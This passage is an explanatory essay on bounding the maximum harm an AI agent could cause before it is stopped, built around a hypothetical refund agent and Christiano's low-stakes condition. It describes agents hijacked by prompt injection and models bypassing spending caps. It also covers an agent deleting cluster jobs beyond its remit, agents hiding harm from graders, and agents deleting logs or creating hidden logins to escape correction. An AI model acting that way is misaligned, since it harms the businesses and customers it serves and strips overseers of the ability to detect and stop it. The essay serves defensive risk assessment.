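# Estimating the maximum harm a bounded number of AI actions could cause

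## The low-stakes condition and the quantity to be measured

The maximum harm of an AI deployment is the most that people could lose if the system acted as harmfully as it could from now until someone stopped it. It depends on how much damage one action can do and how many actions the system can take before a correction takes effect. If the maximum harm is small compared with what is at stake, the deployment is low-stakes. The term "low-stakes" comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

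The question is most pressing for AI agents. Researchers have not agreed on what an agent is, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a definition that is easy to apply: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software services or sending messages to other agents. Here, an action is one output that can affect the world outside the model, such as a payment or a command. Text that a model writes while working out its next step does not count unless someone or something outside the model acts on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used much the same unit when it studied 998,481 tool calls (requests from a model to a piece of software) by its customers' agents. This let the company compare very different deployments, but it analyzed each action in isolation and could not see how actions combine into longer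 sequences. Any estimate of harm that starts from single actions has to account for those combinations.

A model's good behavior in conversation is weak evidence that it will behave well when using tools. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), language models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when working as agents than when working as chatbots.

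A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to read customers' messages, look up their orders and pay refunds, day and night. Each refund is an action. The payment system rejects any refund above $200 and accepts at most 60 an hour from the agent. The agent normally pays about 20 an hour.

### Christiano's definition

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the low-stakes condition in 2021. He defined a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This is a demanding requirement because it rules out situations such as those in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training process or seize resources from humans. In a low-stakes situation, if AI systems tried to do either, people would have time to gather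 more data and retrain them before anything irreversible happened.

Christiano assumed low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train on. He was not describing any real deployment. Rohin Shah, summarising the idea in his Alignment Newsletter, wrote that the assumption would probably fail in practice but was useful because it gave researchers an easier problem to solve first. Asking whether a particular deployment meets the condition is therefore a new use of the idea, and the formal version shows what one would have to measure.

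The system receives a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T]. For the refund agent, an input is a customer's request together with the order record, and an output is the decision to pay or refuse. U[t](y) is the expected utility (how well things turn out on average, by the standards of the people concerned) if someone intervenes to make the system output y at step t and the system is aligned at every later step. Damage per action, written ρ, is a bound on how far two possible outputs can differ:

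U[t](y) − U[t](y′) ≤ ρ, for every step t and every pair of outputs y and y′.

The latency, k, is the delay before a correction, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it makes its decision at step t + k. The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the condition as ρk being small relative to the total value at stake. Christiano's formal goal is for the system's total utility to be within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, so that the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

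The refund agent's worst ordinary mistake is to pay $200 to someone who is owed nothing, so ρ is $200. Suppose the retailer retrains the agent once a week. At 60 refunds an hour, the agent can make 10,080 decisions in that week, so k is 10,080 and ρk is about $2.0 million.

The multiplication depends on the phrase "aligned at every later step." Suppose three customers in a row ask for $200 that they are not owed. If the agent refuses all three, the retailer loses nothing. If it pays the first and behaves well afterwards, the loss is $200. If it also pays the second, the loss is $400, and with the third it is $600. The damage of each action is the increase from one total to the next. These increases add up to the whole loss with no double counting, so the loss from k actions cannot exceed k times the largest possible increase.

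The same phrase can also mislead. Suppose the agent can change the setting that caps refunds, and raises the cap from $200 to $20,000. That action costs nothing if the agent behaves well afterwards, but the next refund can now cost $20,000. Because ρ has to cover every step, including steps that earlier actions have made more dangerous, ρ for this retailer is $20,000, and the ceiling is a hundred times higher than the refund policy suggests. A sum over single actions can therefore account for preparation through the larger damage that later actions can do, even though the preparatory action itself adds nothing.

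### What follows if the condition holds

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that constantly retraining a system as it acts can produce a good outcome when stakes are low, meaning that individual decisions matter little enough. The reward function, the measure of success used in training, must also capture what people care about well enough. The system may do badly for a while on unfamiliar inputs, but those inputs go back into the training data. If fraudsters invent a new kind of false claim, the refund agent may fall for it for some days, and the retailer loses money and retrains the agent. Nobody has to foresee the trick, because good average behaviour is enough, provided that the people grading the decisions can tell good ones from bad ones.

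Good average performance is weak evidence of safety when the stakes are high. On AXRP, Christiano gave the example of a system that appears to work well but tries to kill everyone in "one in every quadrillion decisions". A developer who tested a million decisions would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing that failure. Christiano thought it almost certain that real deployed systems would be able to fail fast enough for single bad decisions to do more harm than any average-case guarantee can bound. The case for relying on averages and retraining therefore depends on the size of ρk, and a developer who makes that case should provide some evidence about that size.

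That evidence concerns the system's surroundings more than its goals. Shah at first doubted that low stakes was an especially clean way to divide up the alignment problem, and suggested to Christiano that researchers could just as well assume the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward function. Christiano replied that this assumption becomes unclear once the system meets a novel input, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it. Shah had been imagining a function that assigns a value to every possible state of the environment, which would leave only one correct extension. Christiano asked how anyone would specify such a function.

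Christiano and Shah agreed on a point Shah had made almost in passing. Low stakes is an assumption about the environment, which is given to the researcher, whereas the finished system's goals result from the method the researcher designs. Someone who assumes good goals can therefore assume away the hard part without noticing. On AXRP, Christiano likened this to "helping yourself to some sort of magical ingredient". Shah revised the opinion he was drafting for the newsletter, and the published version gives this point about the environment as the main reason that assuming low stakes is cleaner than assuming good goals. Christiano admitted to Shah that the separation is imperfect, since U depends partly on the training procedure and a researcher could still cheat a little.

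The retailer can estimate ρ without a theory of the agent's goals. It can look up the refund cap in the payment system and time how long its staff take to revoke the agent's access. It also needs to assess the agent's capabilities, because an agent that can find a flaw in the payment software has a larger ρ than one that can't, even in the same shop with the same written rules.

Christiano also warned against taking too much comfort from the condition. He imagined a world so full of safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand what the systems were doing, because the situation could get worse through a thousand small steps that nobody could make sense of. The refund agent could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it overpays each customer by $3, with a plausible explanation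 in the record every time. It issues 480 refunds on an ordinary day, so the retailer loses $1,440 a day and about $526,000 a year, although no single refund matters. Weekly retraining does not help, because the staff who grade the agent's decisions mark these ones as correct.

### From retraining to stopping the system

Retraining is a slow way to stop a refund agent. A manager who sees that it has gone wrong will cut off its access to payments first and worry about the training data later. For a real deployment, a more useful latency is the number of actions the system can take before someone stops it:

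k = rate of action × (time to detection + time to containment)

Time to detection runs from the first harmful action until someone able to respond recognises it as harmful. Time to containment runs from that moment until the system can take no further harmful action. The formula extends Christiano's definition by ending k when the harmful actions stop, by whatever means, rather than when retraining takes effect.

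Suppose the retailer's finance staff need six hours to recognise a run of bad refunds and two more to reach someone who can revoke the agent's access. Then k is 60 × 8, or 480 actions, and at $200 each the ceiling is $96,000, compared with $2.0 million when weekly retraining was the only correction. The rate used must be the highest the agent's environment allows. The ordinary rate of 20 refunds an hour would give $32,000, a third of the correct ceiling. If the retailer runs several copies of the agent, their rates are added together.

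The two hours cover the whole intervention, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. The paper notes that these activities may overlap and that automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem. For example, a limit of $10,000 a day on total refunds would halt the agent after 50 payments of $200, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem.

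*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses the objection that stopping a system after the harm has happened prevents nothing. It considers an agent that writes software, whose code can enter the shared codebase and reach a product while people are detecting the problem and taking the agent down. The paper proposes a gate, so that nothing the agent writes goes anywhere important until it has passed review. Some problems will still be detected after the code has gone in, so the paper also proposes a quarantine, in which staff trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state and remove it from every build.

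The retailer could copy the gate by holding each refund for 24 hours before paying it. If detection and containment together take eight hours, and staff can cancel pending refunds, none of the 480 bad payments goes out. If detection takes a week, the hold stops only the bad refunds from the last day.

The formula fails for the $3 overpayments. If nobody recognises the harm, time to detection and k have no upper limit, so the product has none either, even if ρ is small. The retailer's losses from these overpayments pass the $96,000 ceiling after 67 days, even though every refund stays within the cap and the containment procedure works perfectly. A ceiling based on a six-hour detection time covers only the kinds of harm that staff would recognise within six hours.

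Containment also does not change the model or recover the lost money, both of which retraining was supposed to do. A retailer that restarts the agent without fixing the fault could lose another $96,000. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, stopping the source can prevent further damage without reversing the earlier consequences.

### Ceiling and expected harm

The figure of $96,000 is a harm ceiling, an upper bound on the total harm possible before correction, under stated assumptions. It is a different quantity from expected harm, which is harm averaged over what is likely to happen, and people who work on risk more often calculate the average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the method that banks use for loans, where the expected loss is the chance of default times the share lost times the amount owed. For an AI agent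 this becomes:

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

Blast radius is how much an action can affect, measured in records, accounts or dollars. Severity is lower when more of the harm is recoverable. If each step independently has a small chance h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful step in the T steps before a review is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

If the refund agent has a one-in-100,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each refund and is reviewed after 480 refunds, the probability of at least one harmful action is about 0.48%. If the exposure is the full $96,000 and the retailer can recover half of what it loses, the expected harm is about $230. Doubling the number of refunds to 960 raises the probability to 0.955%, which is slightly less than double. The paper describes the probability as rising faster than in proportion to the number of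 steps, but under its own formula it rises slightly slower.

The $230 estimate of expected harm is weak because it depends on h, whose value is invented. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* acknowledges that h is hard to estimate for real agents too, because harmful actions are rare, their frequency shifts, and attackers work to make any past estimate wrong. If h were one in a thousand, expected harm would rise to about $18,300, but the ceiling would stay at $96,000 because it doesn't depend on h. The ceiling doesn't measure likelihood, so two agents with the same ceiling may differ enormously in how often they do harm.

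Christiano's ρ doesn't quite match either of the two quantities. U is an *expected* utility, so an email with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 million lawsuit counts as $1,000 of damage. That is reasonable when the aim is good performance over many decisions. To put a ceiling on harm, we have to count the same email as $1 million and define damage per action as the largest loss the action can cause.

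An insurer setting a premium would want the expected loss, but the retailer needs the maximum loss to decide whether to switch the agent on at all. It has to compare that maximum with what it can afford to lose. A national chain can absorb a loss of $96,000, but the same loss may put a shop with $90,000 in the bank out of business.

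## Choices to fix before estimating: boundary, harm scale and assumed behaviour

The $96,000 ceiling depended on four choices that the retailer made without noticing. It counted one agent and nothing connected to it, measured harm only in money, assumed every refund would be as bad as possible, and estimated the maximum loss rather than a level that losses would rarely exceed.

These choices matter more when an agent can do several kinds of harm. Suppose the retailer expands the refund agent's job. The agent can now make up to 120 refunds an hour, each for at most $500, and the payment software stops it once it has paid out $20,000 in a day. It can also read the records of 200,000 customers and send them email. On an ordinary day it still makes about 480 refunds, averaging about $30.

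### What counts as one deployment

The retailer needs more than a model's name to identify what it is estimating. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the deployed system as its unit, described by the model version, the software around the model, tools, credentials, hosting environment, accountable owner and the time when this configuration was in force. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. The risks differ because, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) explain in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a model only proposes an action, and the surrounding software determines whether it happens.

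The retailer first has to account for copies of the agent. Suppose one copy answers web chats and another answers email, each with its own login to the payment software. If the $20,000 daily cap applies to each login, the two copies can pay out $40,000 a day. They belong in one estimate, partly because they run on the same model and a single fault could affect both. The retailer therefore gives all copies one shared login, so that the limits of 120 refunds an hour and $20,000 a day apply to the whole deployment.

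Sub-agents, which an agent starts or directs to do part of its work, can combine permissions that look harmless separately. Suppose one sub-agent can read customer records and another can send email, but neither can do both. Together they can email out the customer list. Hsu and colleagues would record that combined action and test the system as a whole. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking first what each part could do alone, then what the parts could do together.

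Clymer and colleagues also put people inside the boundary, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. The retailer's finance staff belong there because the latency depends on how fast they react. But a reviewer who approves everything adds little protection. Hsu and colleagues accept a claim of human approval only if the logs show that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes change or reject them.

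Other companies' agents are harder to place inside or outside the boundary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. An organisation can impose limits on the whole system only in the first case. If the refund agent asks a courier's agent to confirm that a parcel has come back, the retailer can't limit what the courier's agent does elsewhere. The retailer can still include in its estimate what that agent may do on its behalf, such as confirming a return that nobody has inspected.

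In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano drew a much wider boundary, applying the condition to "all of the AI systems in the world". A retailer can't estimate what all those systems could do, so its ceiling covers only its own deployment and can't rule out serious harm from many retailers' agents failing in the same week. The estimate can also become outdated, since a new model, tool or credential can change what the deployment can do.

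### Separate scales for different harms

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue for representing harm as a list of quantities rather than converting it all into money, because they see no defensible exchange rate between an exposed record, a dollar and a breach of the rules. At ten cents a record, exposing the records of all 200,000 of the retailer's customers would count as $20,000, the same as one day's refunds. At $10 a record, it would count as $2 million. Whether the deployment looked safe would therefore depend on an exchange rate that nobody had measured.

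A severity score can hide the same judgement. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a task a weight of 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Its safety score is one minus the average weight across all tasks, so four tasks with low-severity violations count as much as one with a high-severity violation. The paper leaves this score out of its overall reliability figure because averaging could hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

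The alternative is to give each kind of harm its own unit, ceiling and threshold. If Hᵢ is the ceiling on harm of kind i and Lᵢ is the most that the people responsible will accept, the deployment passes only if Hᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every i. A good result on one scale can't make up for a bad one on another. The retailer might choose these thresholds:

| Harm | Unit | Most the retailer will accept before the agent is stopped |
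|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars lost by the retailer | $50,000 |
| Records | Customers whose data reaches an outsider | 1,000 |
| People hurt | Customers injured or defrauded after acting on an email | 20 |
| Loss of correction | Actions that stop staff from seeing or halting what the agent does | None |

The agent can read 200,000 records, so it fails on the second row unless something limits how many it can disclose before staff stop it. A retailer that assessed only refunds would miss this failure.

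The third row is needed because the agent can send email. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire tricked customer-service chatbots into sending phishing emails from companies' own addresses. Such an email harms the people who trust it, and their losses may never appear in the retailer's accounts. Someone could also be injured if an email wrongly told customers that a recalled heater was safe.

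Loss of correction needs its own row because it affects the other three. If the agent deletes the logs finance staff rely on, or creates a second login they don't know about, there may be no upper limit on how long it takes to detect or contain the harm. No money has moved at that point, so an estimate of the harm in dollars could be zero.

The thresholds still involve judgement, but anyone can see and dispute them. An agent could cause harm just under every threshold in the same incident, so the retailer should set them at levels that it and its customers could bear all at once.

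### Three assumptions about behaviour

**Random error** gives the lowest ceiling. Suppose the agent wrongly pays one refund in 200, each error is independent of the others, and each costs the full $500. With 480 refunds a day, the retailer should expect an average of 2.4 errors a day, and more than eight on only about one day in 1,200. Eight errors cost $4,000, which is a reasonable ceiling for a day's losses on this assumption.

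There is some evidence that agents fail this way. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, running each task five times, and found that agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. In one of their two benchmarks, a simulation of airline customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and severe violations were rare. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues divided models' errors into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varies between attempts (variance). The longer the models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, although the main models they tested date from 2025.

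Neither study justifies treating errors as independent across customers. An agent that misreads the returns policy may make the same mistake for everyone the policy covers, and hundreds of refunds would then be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also left out deliberate attacks.

**Hijacking** usually works through indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a product review. Suppose refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, and a gang has placed 25 orders of $500 each. The gang could take $12,500 in a day by hijacking the agent. A vandal who didn't care where the money went could make the agent pay out the full $20,000. The ceiling for a hijacked agent therefore depends on what the retailer assumes about the attacker's aims and resources.

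Assuming that the attack fails would be unwise. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The entrants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, so these rates don't show how often hijacking happens in practice. But even at 0.5%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with scenarios that include data theft and unintended payments.

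The risk also differs between the agent's powers. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attacker against agents in more than 50 simulated environments. Its success rate was about 25% against the most robust agent and nearly 60% against the weakest. Attacks succeeded more often in email and messaging than in payments and online shopping, which suggests that the refund agent's mailbox may be easier to abuse than its refunds. The study also found that protective instructions in the prompt were not enough. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps, so the retailer can count on its $20,000 cap only if the agent cannot change it.

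**Worst available action** means that the agent does the most harmful thing it can at every step. The agent needs no accomplice or motive. It could pay 40 refunds of $500 to arbitrary customers and reach the $20,000 cap in 20 minutes. If it could also remove the cap, it could pay out $1.44 million in a day within the hourly limit.

Christiano's ρ already makes this assumption, because it covers every possible output, however unlikely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst case. One is that an attacker or the system itself may be selecting for harmful actions, in which case they should be expected even if they are a tiny share of the possible actions. Another, which applies even without an opponent, is that a method that works in the worst case also works in easier conditions. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message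 for this reason. Similarly, if the retailer's ceiling holds for the worst action, it also covers random errors and hijacking within the same boundary.

However, the assumption may rule out useful systems, and it gives the retailer no credit for choosing a better-behaved model. If nothing is selecting for harmful actions, their frequency matters, and the essay warns against confusing this situation with one where something is selecting for them. The worst available action is still the best starting point for estimating a ceiling, because people know far less about an agent's motives than about its payment limits. Assuming random error or hijacking is more useful for estimating expected harm and deciding which safeguards to pay for first.

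### A maximum or a rarely exceeded level

Losses have a stated small probability of exceeding the $4,000 figure, while the $20,000 figure is a maximum. Clymer and colleagues also use a probability standard for catastrophes, asking developers to show that the probability of one over the whole period of deployment is below a threshold such as 0.1%. They recommend stricter thresholds for worse outcomes.

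The chance of exceeding a given level of harm depends heavily on the period. If the retailer loses more than $4,000 on one day in 1,200, it has about a 26% chance of at least one such day in a year. To bring that yearly chance below 0.1%, the retailer would have to raise the level to $6,000. Aviation regulators include the period in their target, which Rabanser and colleagues give as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

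Attackers make any such probability unreliable. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, attacks set off 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. The loss at the 99.9% level was 210 times the average. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration, so the result shows only how an average can mislead. A retailer that calculated its error rate from six months without an attack would have learned very little about its largest potential losses.

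A maximum avoids that problem, but it always depends on some assumptions. The retailer's $20,000 holds only if the payment software applies the cap correctly and the agent can't get around it. A claim like this is easier to refute than a one-in-1,200 claim, because one test payment above the cap is enough, while checking the probability would take years of ordinary trading.

The retailer can use different standards for different harms. For everyday refund errors, it budgets for the level it expects to exceed less than once in 1,000 years. For hijacking and the worst available action, it requires a maximum on every scale and records which limits that maximum relies on.

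## Bounding the damage of a single action

To estimate ρ, the damage per action, the retailer lists every kind of action its agent can take and finds out what each one can reach. It then works out the loss from the worst possible use of each action and subtracts only what it is certain to recover. The largest remaining figure on each harm scale is ρ for that scale.

### The action inventory

The list should come from the software the agent is connected to, because a job description leaves out actions nobody intended the agent to take. Suppose the retailer checks its email tool and finds two settings left over from a marketing campaign. One sends a message to the whole customer mailing list, and the other attaches a $45 apology voucher. The refund agent can change both settings, though nobody meant it to use either.

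| Action | What it can reach | Loss from the worst single use |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Any paid order | $500 |
| Search customer records | All 200,000 records | None until the records leave the company |
| Change an email setting | Mailing list, vouchers, attachments | None until the agent sends something |
| Send an email | All 200,000 customers | $9 million in vouchers, 200,000 records disclosed or 200,000 people misled |

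The last column ignores what the agent is supposed to do, because the agent may do something else. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's account of the company's disclosures, an agent working on a sensitive computing cluster deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this was an accident and that the agent meant to remove only jobs belonging to it, but the company has no monitoring record to check. An inventory entry would have covered this loss if it read "deletes any job it can reach", but not if it read "deletes its own jobs". The second column is hard to fill in because an agent may be able to reach more than it has formal permission to.

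The easiest way to underestimate the maximum loss is to count on recovering money. If the retailer's bank reverses nine out of ten mistaken refunds, a $500 refund loses $50 on average, but the one that isn't reversed still costs $500. Someone choosing which refunds to fake would choose ones that the bank can't reverse. The retailer could subtract a $100 deposit that it already held from the customer, but not money that it only expects to get back.

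### Probability, severity and blast radius

Nagaraj and Lee's formula for expected harm, probability × severity × blast radius, uses some of the same information. They break severity down further:

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

ψ = probability of detecting the harm in time × probability of repairing it once detected

Suppose staff catch 90% of bad refunds in time and recover the money in 80% of those cases. Then ψ is 0.72, and a bad $500 refund has a severity of $140. If one refund in 1,000 is bad, the expected harm is 14 cents per refund, or about $67 a day at 480 refunds.

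The retailer can budget for that $67, but the ceiling has to hold however unlikely a bad refund is, so its calculation ignores probability and excludes only impossible actions. It also leaves out the recovery term, because ψ is a product of two probabilities. The ceiling is therefore the full $500.

The bound still includes blast radius, at its largest value. Nagaraj and Lee compare this with how banks count part of a customer's unused credit line as exposure, because borrowers in trouble tend to draw on it. Similarly, an attack may activate permissions that an agent has never used, such as the refund agent's access to the mailing list. An attack can also make harmful actions both more likely and harder to detect, so multiplying three separate averages underestimates even the expected harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times that product.

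A second published measure is closer to a ceiling. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each resource r a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and gives each session a budget that the agent uses up as it acts. The "maximal blast radius" is the set of resources that the agent may use and can still afford:

BR_max = permitted resources ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed}

Here β_max is the budget and β_consumed is the amount already used. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a customer record scores 0.72 and an external email 0.78. With a budget of 1.6, an agent that has used one of each has 0.10 left, which is less than the 0.14 needed for a calendar entry. Software outside the model tracks the amount used. A sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used and can't receive a larger budget, which allowed Muruaga to prove that the maximal blast radius never grows when agents delegate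 work.

This formula contains no probability, but it produces a list of resources rather than an amount of harm. The result also depends on what the retailer counts as one resource. If each customer record is a resource, the budget of 1.6 stops the agent at its third record. If the whole database is one resource, Muruaga's score of 0.88 for a production database is within the budget, so a single permitted use could expose all 200,000 customers.

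Someone also has to supply the scores. Muruaga says that "infrastructure" assigns them when a company deploys the agent, but in practice people have to decide what the infrastructure will contain. They would start from documents that many companies already keep, such as classifications of sensitive data and analyses of what an outage would cost. The default score is a weighted average:

blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

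Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, score an action on much the same three factors but take the highest score instead of an average. They leave out likelihood because they want a bound on impact. Taking the maximum can reverse a ranking. Muruaga rates a production database at 0.9 for scope, 0.9 for irreversibility and 0.8 for sensitivity, and an external email at 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5 on the same factors. The database is worse on the weighted average (0.88 to 0.78), but the email is worse on the maximum (1.0 to 0.9). The maximum is the better rule for bounding impact, because low sensitivity doesn't make an email easier to recall.

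The retailer can't tell from either score whether an action could exceed its chosen thresholds of $50,000 lost or 1,000 records disclosed. Scores like these are more useful for deciding which actions need a person's approval. To calculate ρ, the retailer should measure harm in dollars, records and people. Someone still has to estimate these figures, and Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating such quantities from real deployments as an unsolved problem.

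### Damage that depends on earlier actions

Two rows of the inventory show no loss, but actions like these can make a later loss possible. Suppose the agent sets the recipients to the whole mailing list, attaches the $45 voucher, and sends the email. If all 200,000 customers spend their vouchers and the retailer has to honor them, it loses $9 million. If the agent had behaved well after the first or second step, it would have restored the settings and nobody would have lost anything, so the whole loss counts against the third action.

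Let L_j be the total loss if the first j actions are as harmful as possible and the agent behaves well from then on. L_0 is zero, because with no harmful actions there is no loss. The loss from k harmful actions can then be written as:

L_k = (L_1 − L_0) + (L_2 − L_1) + … + (L_k − L_{k−1})

The middle terms of this telescoping sum cancel, leaving L_k − L_0. Each bracket is the damage done by one action in the state left by the earlier actions. If no bracket is larger than ρ, the sum is at most kρ.

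Christiano used the same identity in *low stakes alignment* to show that an AI system's total shortfall relative to an aligned system is the sum of its shortfalls at each decision. He defined the utilities as conditional on the state of the world just before the system chooses, and the bound on total damage depends on this definition.

For the voucher email, the three brackets are $0, $0 and $9 million. Suppose the retailer had estimated ρ on an ordinary morning, with the email settings at their defaults. The worst single action available would have been a $500 refund, so the retailer would have concluded that three actions could cost at most $1,500. But $500 doesn't bound the third bracket, because the third action takes place in a state that didn't exist that morning. To bound k actions, ρ has to cover every state that the first k − 1 could bring about, which makes ρ $9 million here.

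The resulting ceiling of 3 × $9 million, or $27 million, is valid but about three times too high. The retailer can tighten it by bounding each step separately. If the agent needs at least two preparatory actions before it can send the mass email, the first two steps can cost at most $500 each, and the total is at most $9,001,000. This tighter bound depends on the retailer knowing the possible routes. An agent that found a way to attach the voucher and choose the mailing list in one action could cause the full loss a step sooner than the retailer assumed.

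Assuming that the agent behaves well afterwards creates a different problem. Suppose it schedules the voucher email for midnight. A well-behaved agent would then cancel the email, so by Christiano's definition scheduling it causes no loss. But if staff cut off the agent's access at 11 p.m. without checking the outbox, the email still goes out. When the correction is a shutdown, the retailer should define L_j as the loss if the agent does nothing after action j. The sum still telescopes, and scheduling the email now counts as causing a $9 million loss.

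Harm can also build up without any single step looking like preparation. Shi and colleagues describe reports from December 2025 that the agent built into the Doubao AI Phone got many users' accounts frozen on services such as WeChat and Alipay. Users had asked it to grab tickets and flash-sale items, and it tapped the screen faster than any person could, which triggered the services' anti-bot defenses. An inventory of that agent's actions might have listed the harm of one tap as zero, but the harm of the tap that triggered a freeze depended on how many taps had come just before it.

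One remedy is to keep the agent out of the dangerous states. Muruaga's system records the types of action an agent has taken during a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside the company. Muruaga tested it on InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on AI agents that includes 544 attempts to steal data. The system reduced the number of successful attempts from 544 to zero. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of prohibited combinations, 39.9% succeeded again. The protection therefore depends on someone listing the right combinations in advance. An agent that read a document, copied it somewhere else and then sent the copy also got past the rules about pairs, and only a rule about all three steps stopped it.

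The rules also reduce the share of users' tasks that the agent completes. In a separate test with the agent under attack, that share fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions outright.

### Limits enforced outside the model

The retailer doesn't have to trace every sequence of actions if something outside the model directly limits the total loss. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe nested limits of this kind: an isolated environment for running the agent's programs, then restrictions on files and network access, then rate limits and spending caps. They acknowledge that tighter limits make an agent less useful, and suggest looking for the tightest ones that still let it do its job.

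These limits have to be in software that the agent can't change. Muruaga contrasts them with a prompt instruction such as "always ask before deleting", which a model can ignore or an attacker can override. If a gateway between the model and its tools checks each action, a refused action never reaches the tool, whatever text the model produces.

Each kind of limit bounds a different quantity. A cap on the value of one refund bounds ρ, and a cap on refunds per hour bounds k for any given period. A cap on total spending bounds the sum. If B is the most that the payment software will release before the agent is stopped, then:

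loss through refunds ≤ min(kρ, B)

Without the total cap, the agent could issue 120 refunds an hour at $500 each and pay out $480,000 in eight hours. The cap limits the total to $20,000, regardless of the order in which the agent acts.

The inventory showed that money can leave by routes other than refunds, so the retailer changes the email tool. The agent can now write only to the customer whose case is open, with no vouchers, no attachments and at most 2,000 bytes of text. It can no longer create the state in which one email costs $9 million, and ρ for money returns to $500. If a customer's name and contact details take up 100 bytes, one email can disclose 20 records instead of 200,000, and it can mislead only one customer. The retailer's thresholds were 1,000 records disclosed and 20 people misled, so the agent would now need 50 emails to reach the first and 20 to reach the second.

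Limits on outgoing data work especially well when the thing worth stealing is large. A model's weights are the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A terabyte of weights is 10¹² bytes. If the computers holding the weights can send out no more than one megabyte, or 10⁶ bytes, a second, copying them takes:

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

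The limit gives the developer 11.6 days to notice and stop the theft, but doesn't prevent it by itself. How useful the limit is therefore depends on how long detection takes.

Anthropic uses limits of this kind, which its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other security measures. Anthropic expected to gradually lower the permitted rate until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. Working out the limits had already helped the company understand what data was leaving its systems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the limits first among ten notable security controls and said they would make theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect.

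Neither description gives the permitted rate or the expected time to detection, perhaps for good security reasons, so an outsider can't repeat the 11.6-day calculation with real numbers. The limits were still on the list in August 2026, but according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. The published evidence shows that a major developer uses such limits but isn't enough to establish a bound.

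A developer can't set the rate limit as low as it likes, because customers need their answers. A company that sends out a terabyte of legitimate data a day from the computers that hold its weights needs a limit of at least 11.6 megabytes a second. A thief who took over all of that capacity could copy a terabyte of weights in one day, but customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who used a tenth of it would need about ten days and might attract much less attention. The time available to the defender therefore depends on both the limit and how much extra traffic could leave unnoticed.

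### How limits fail

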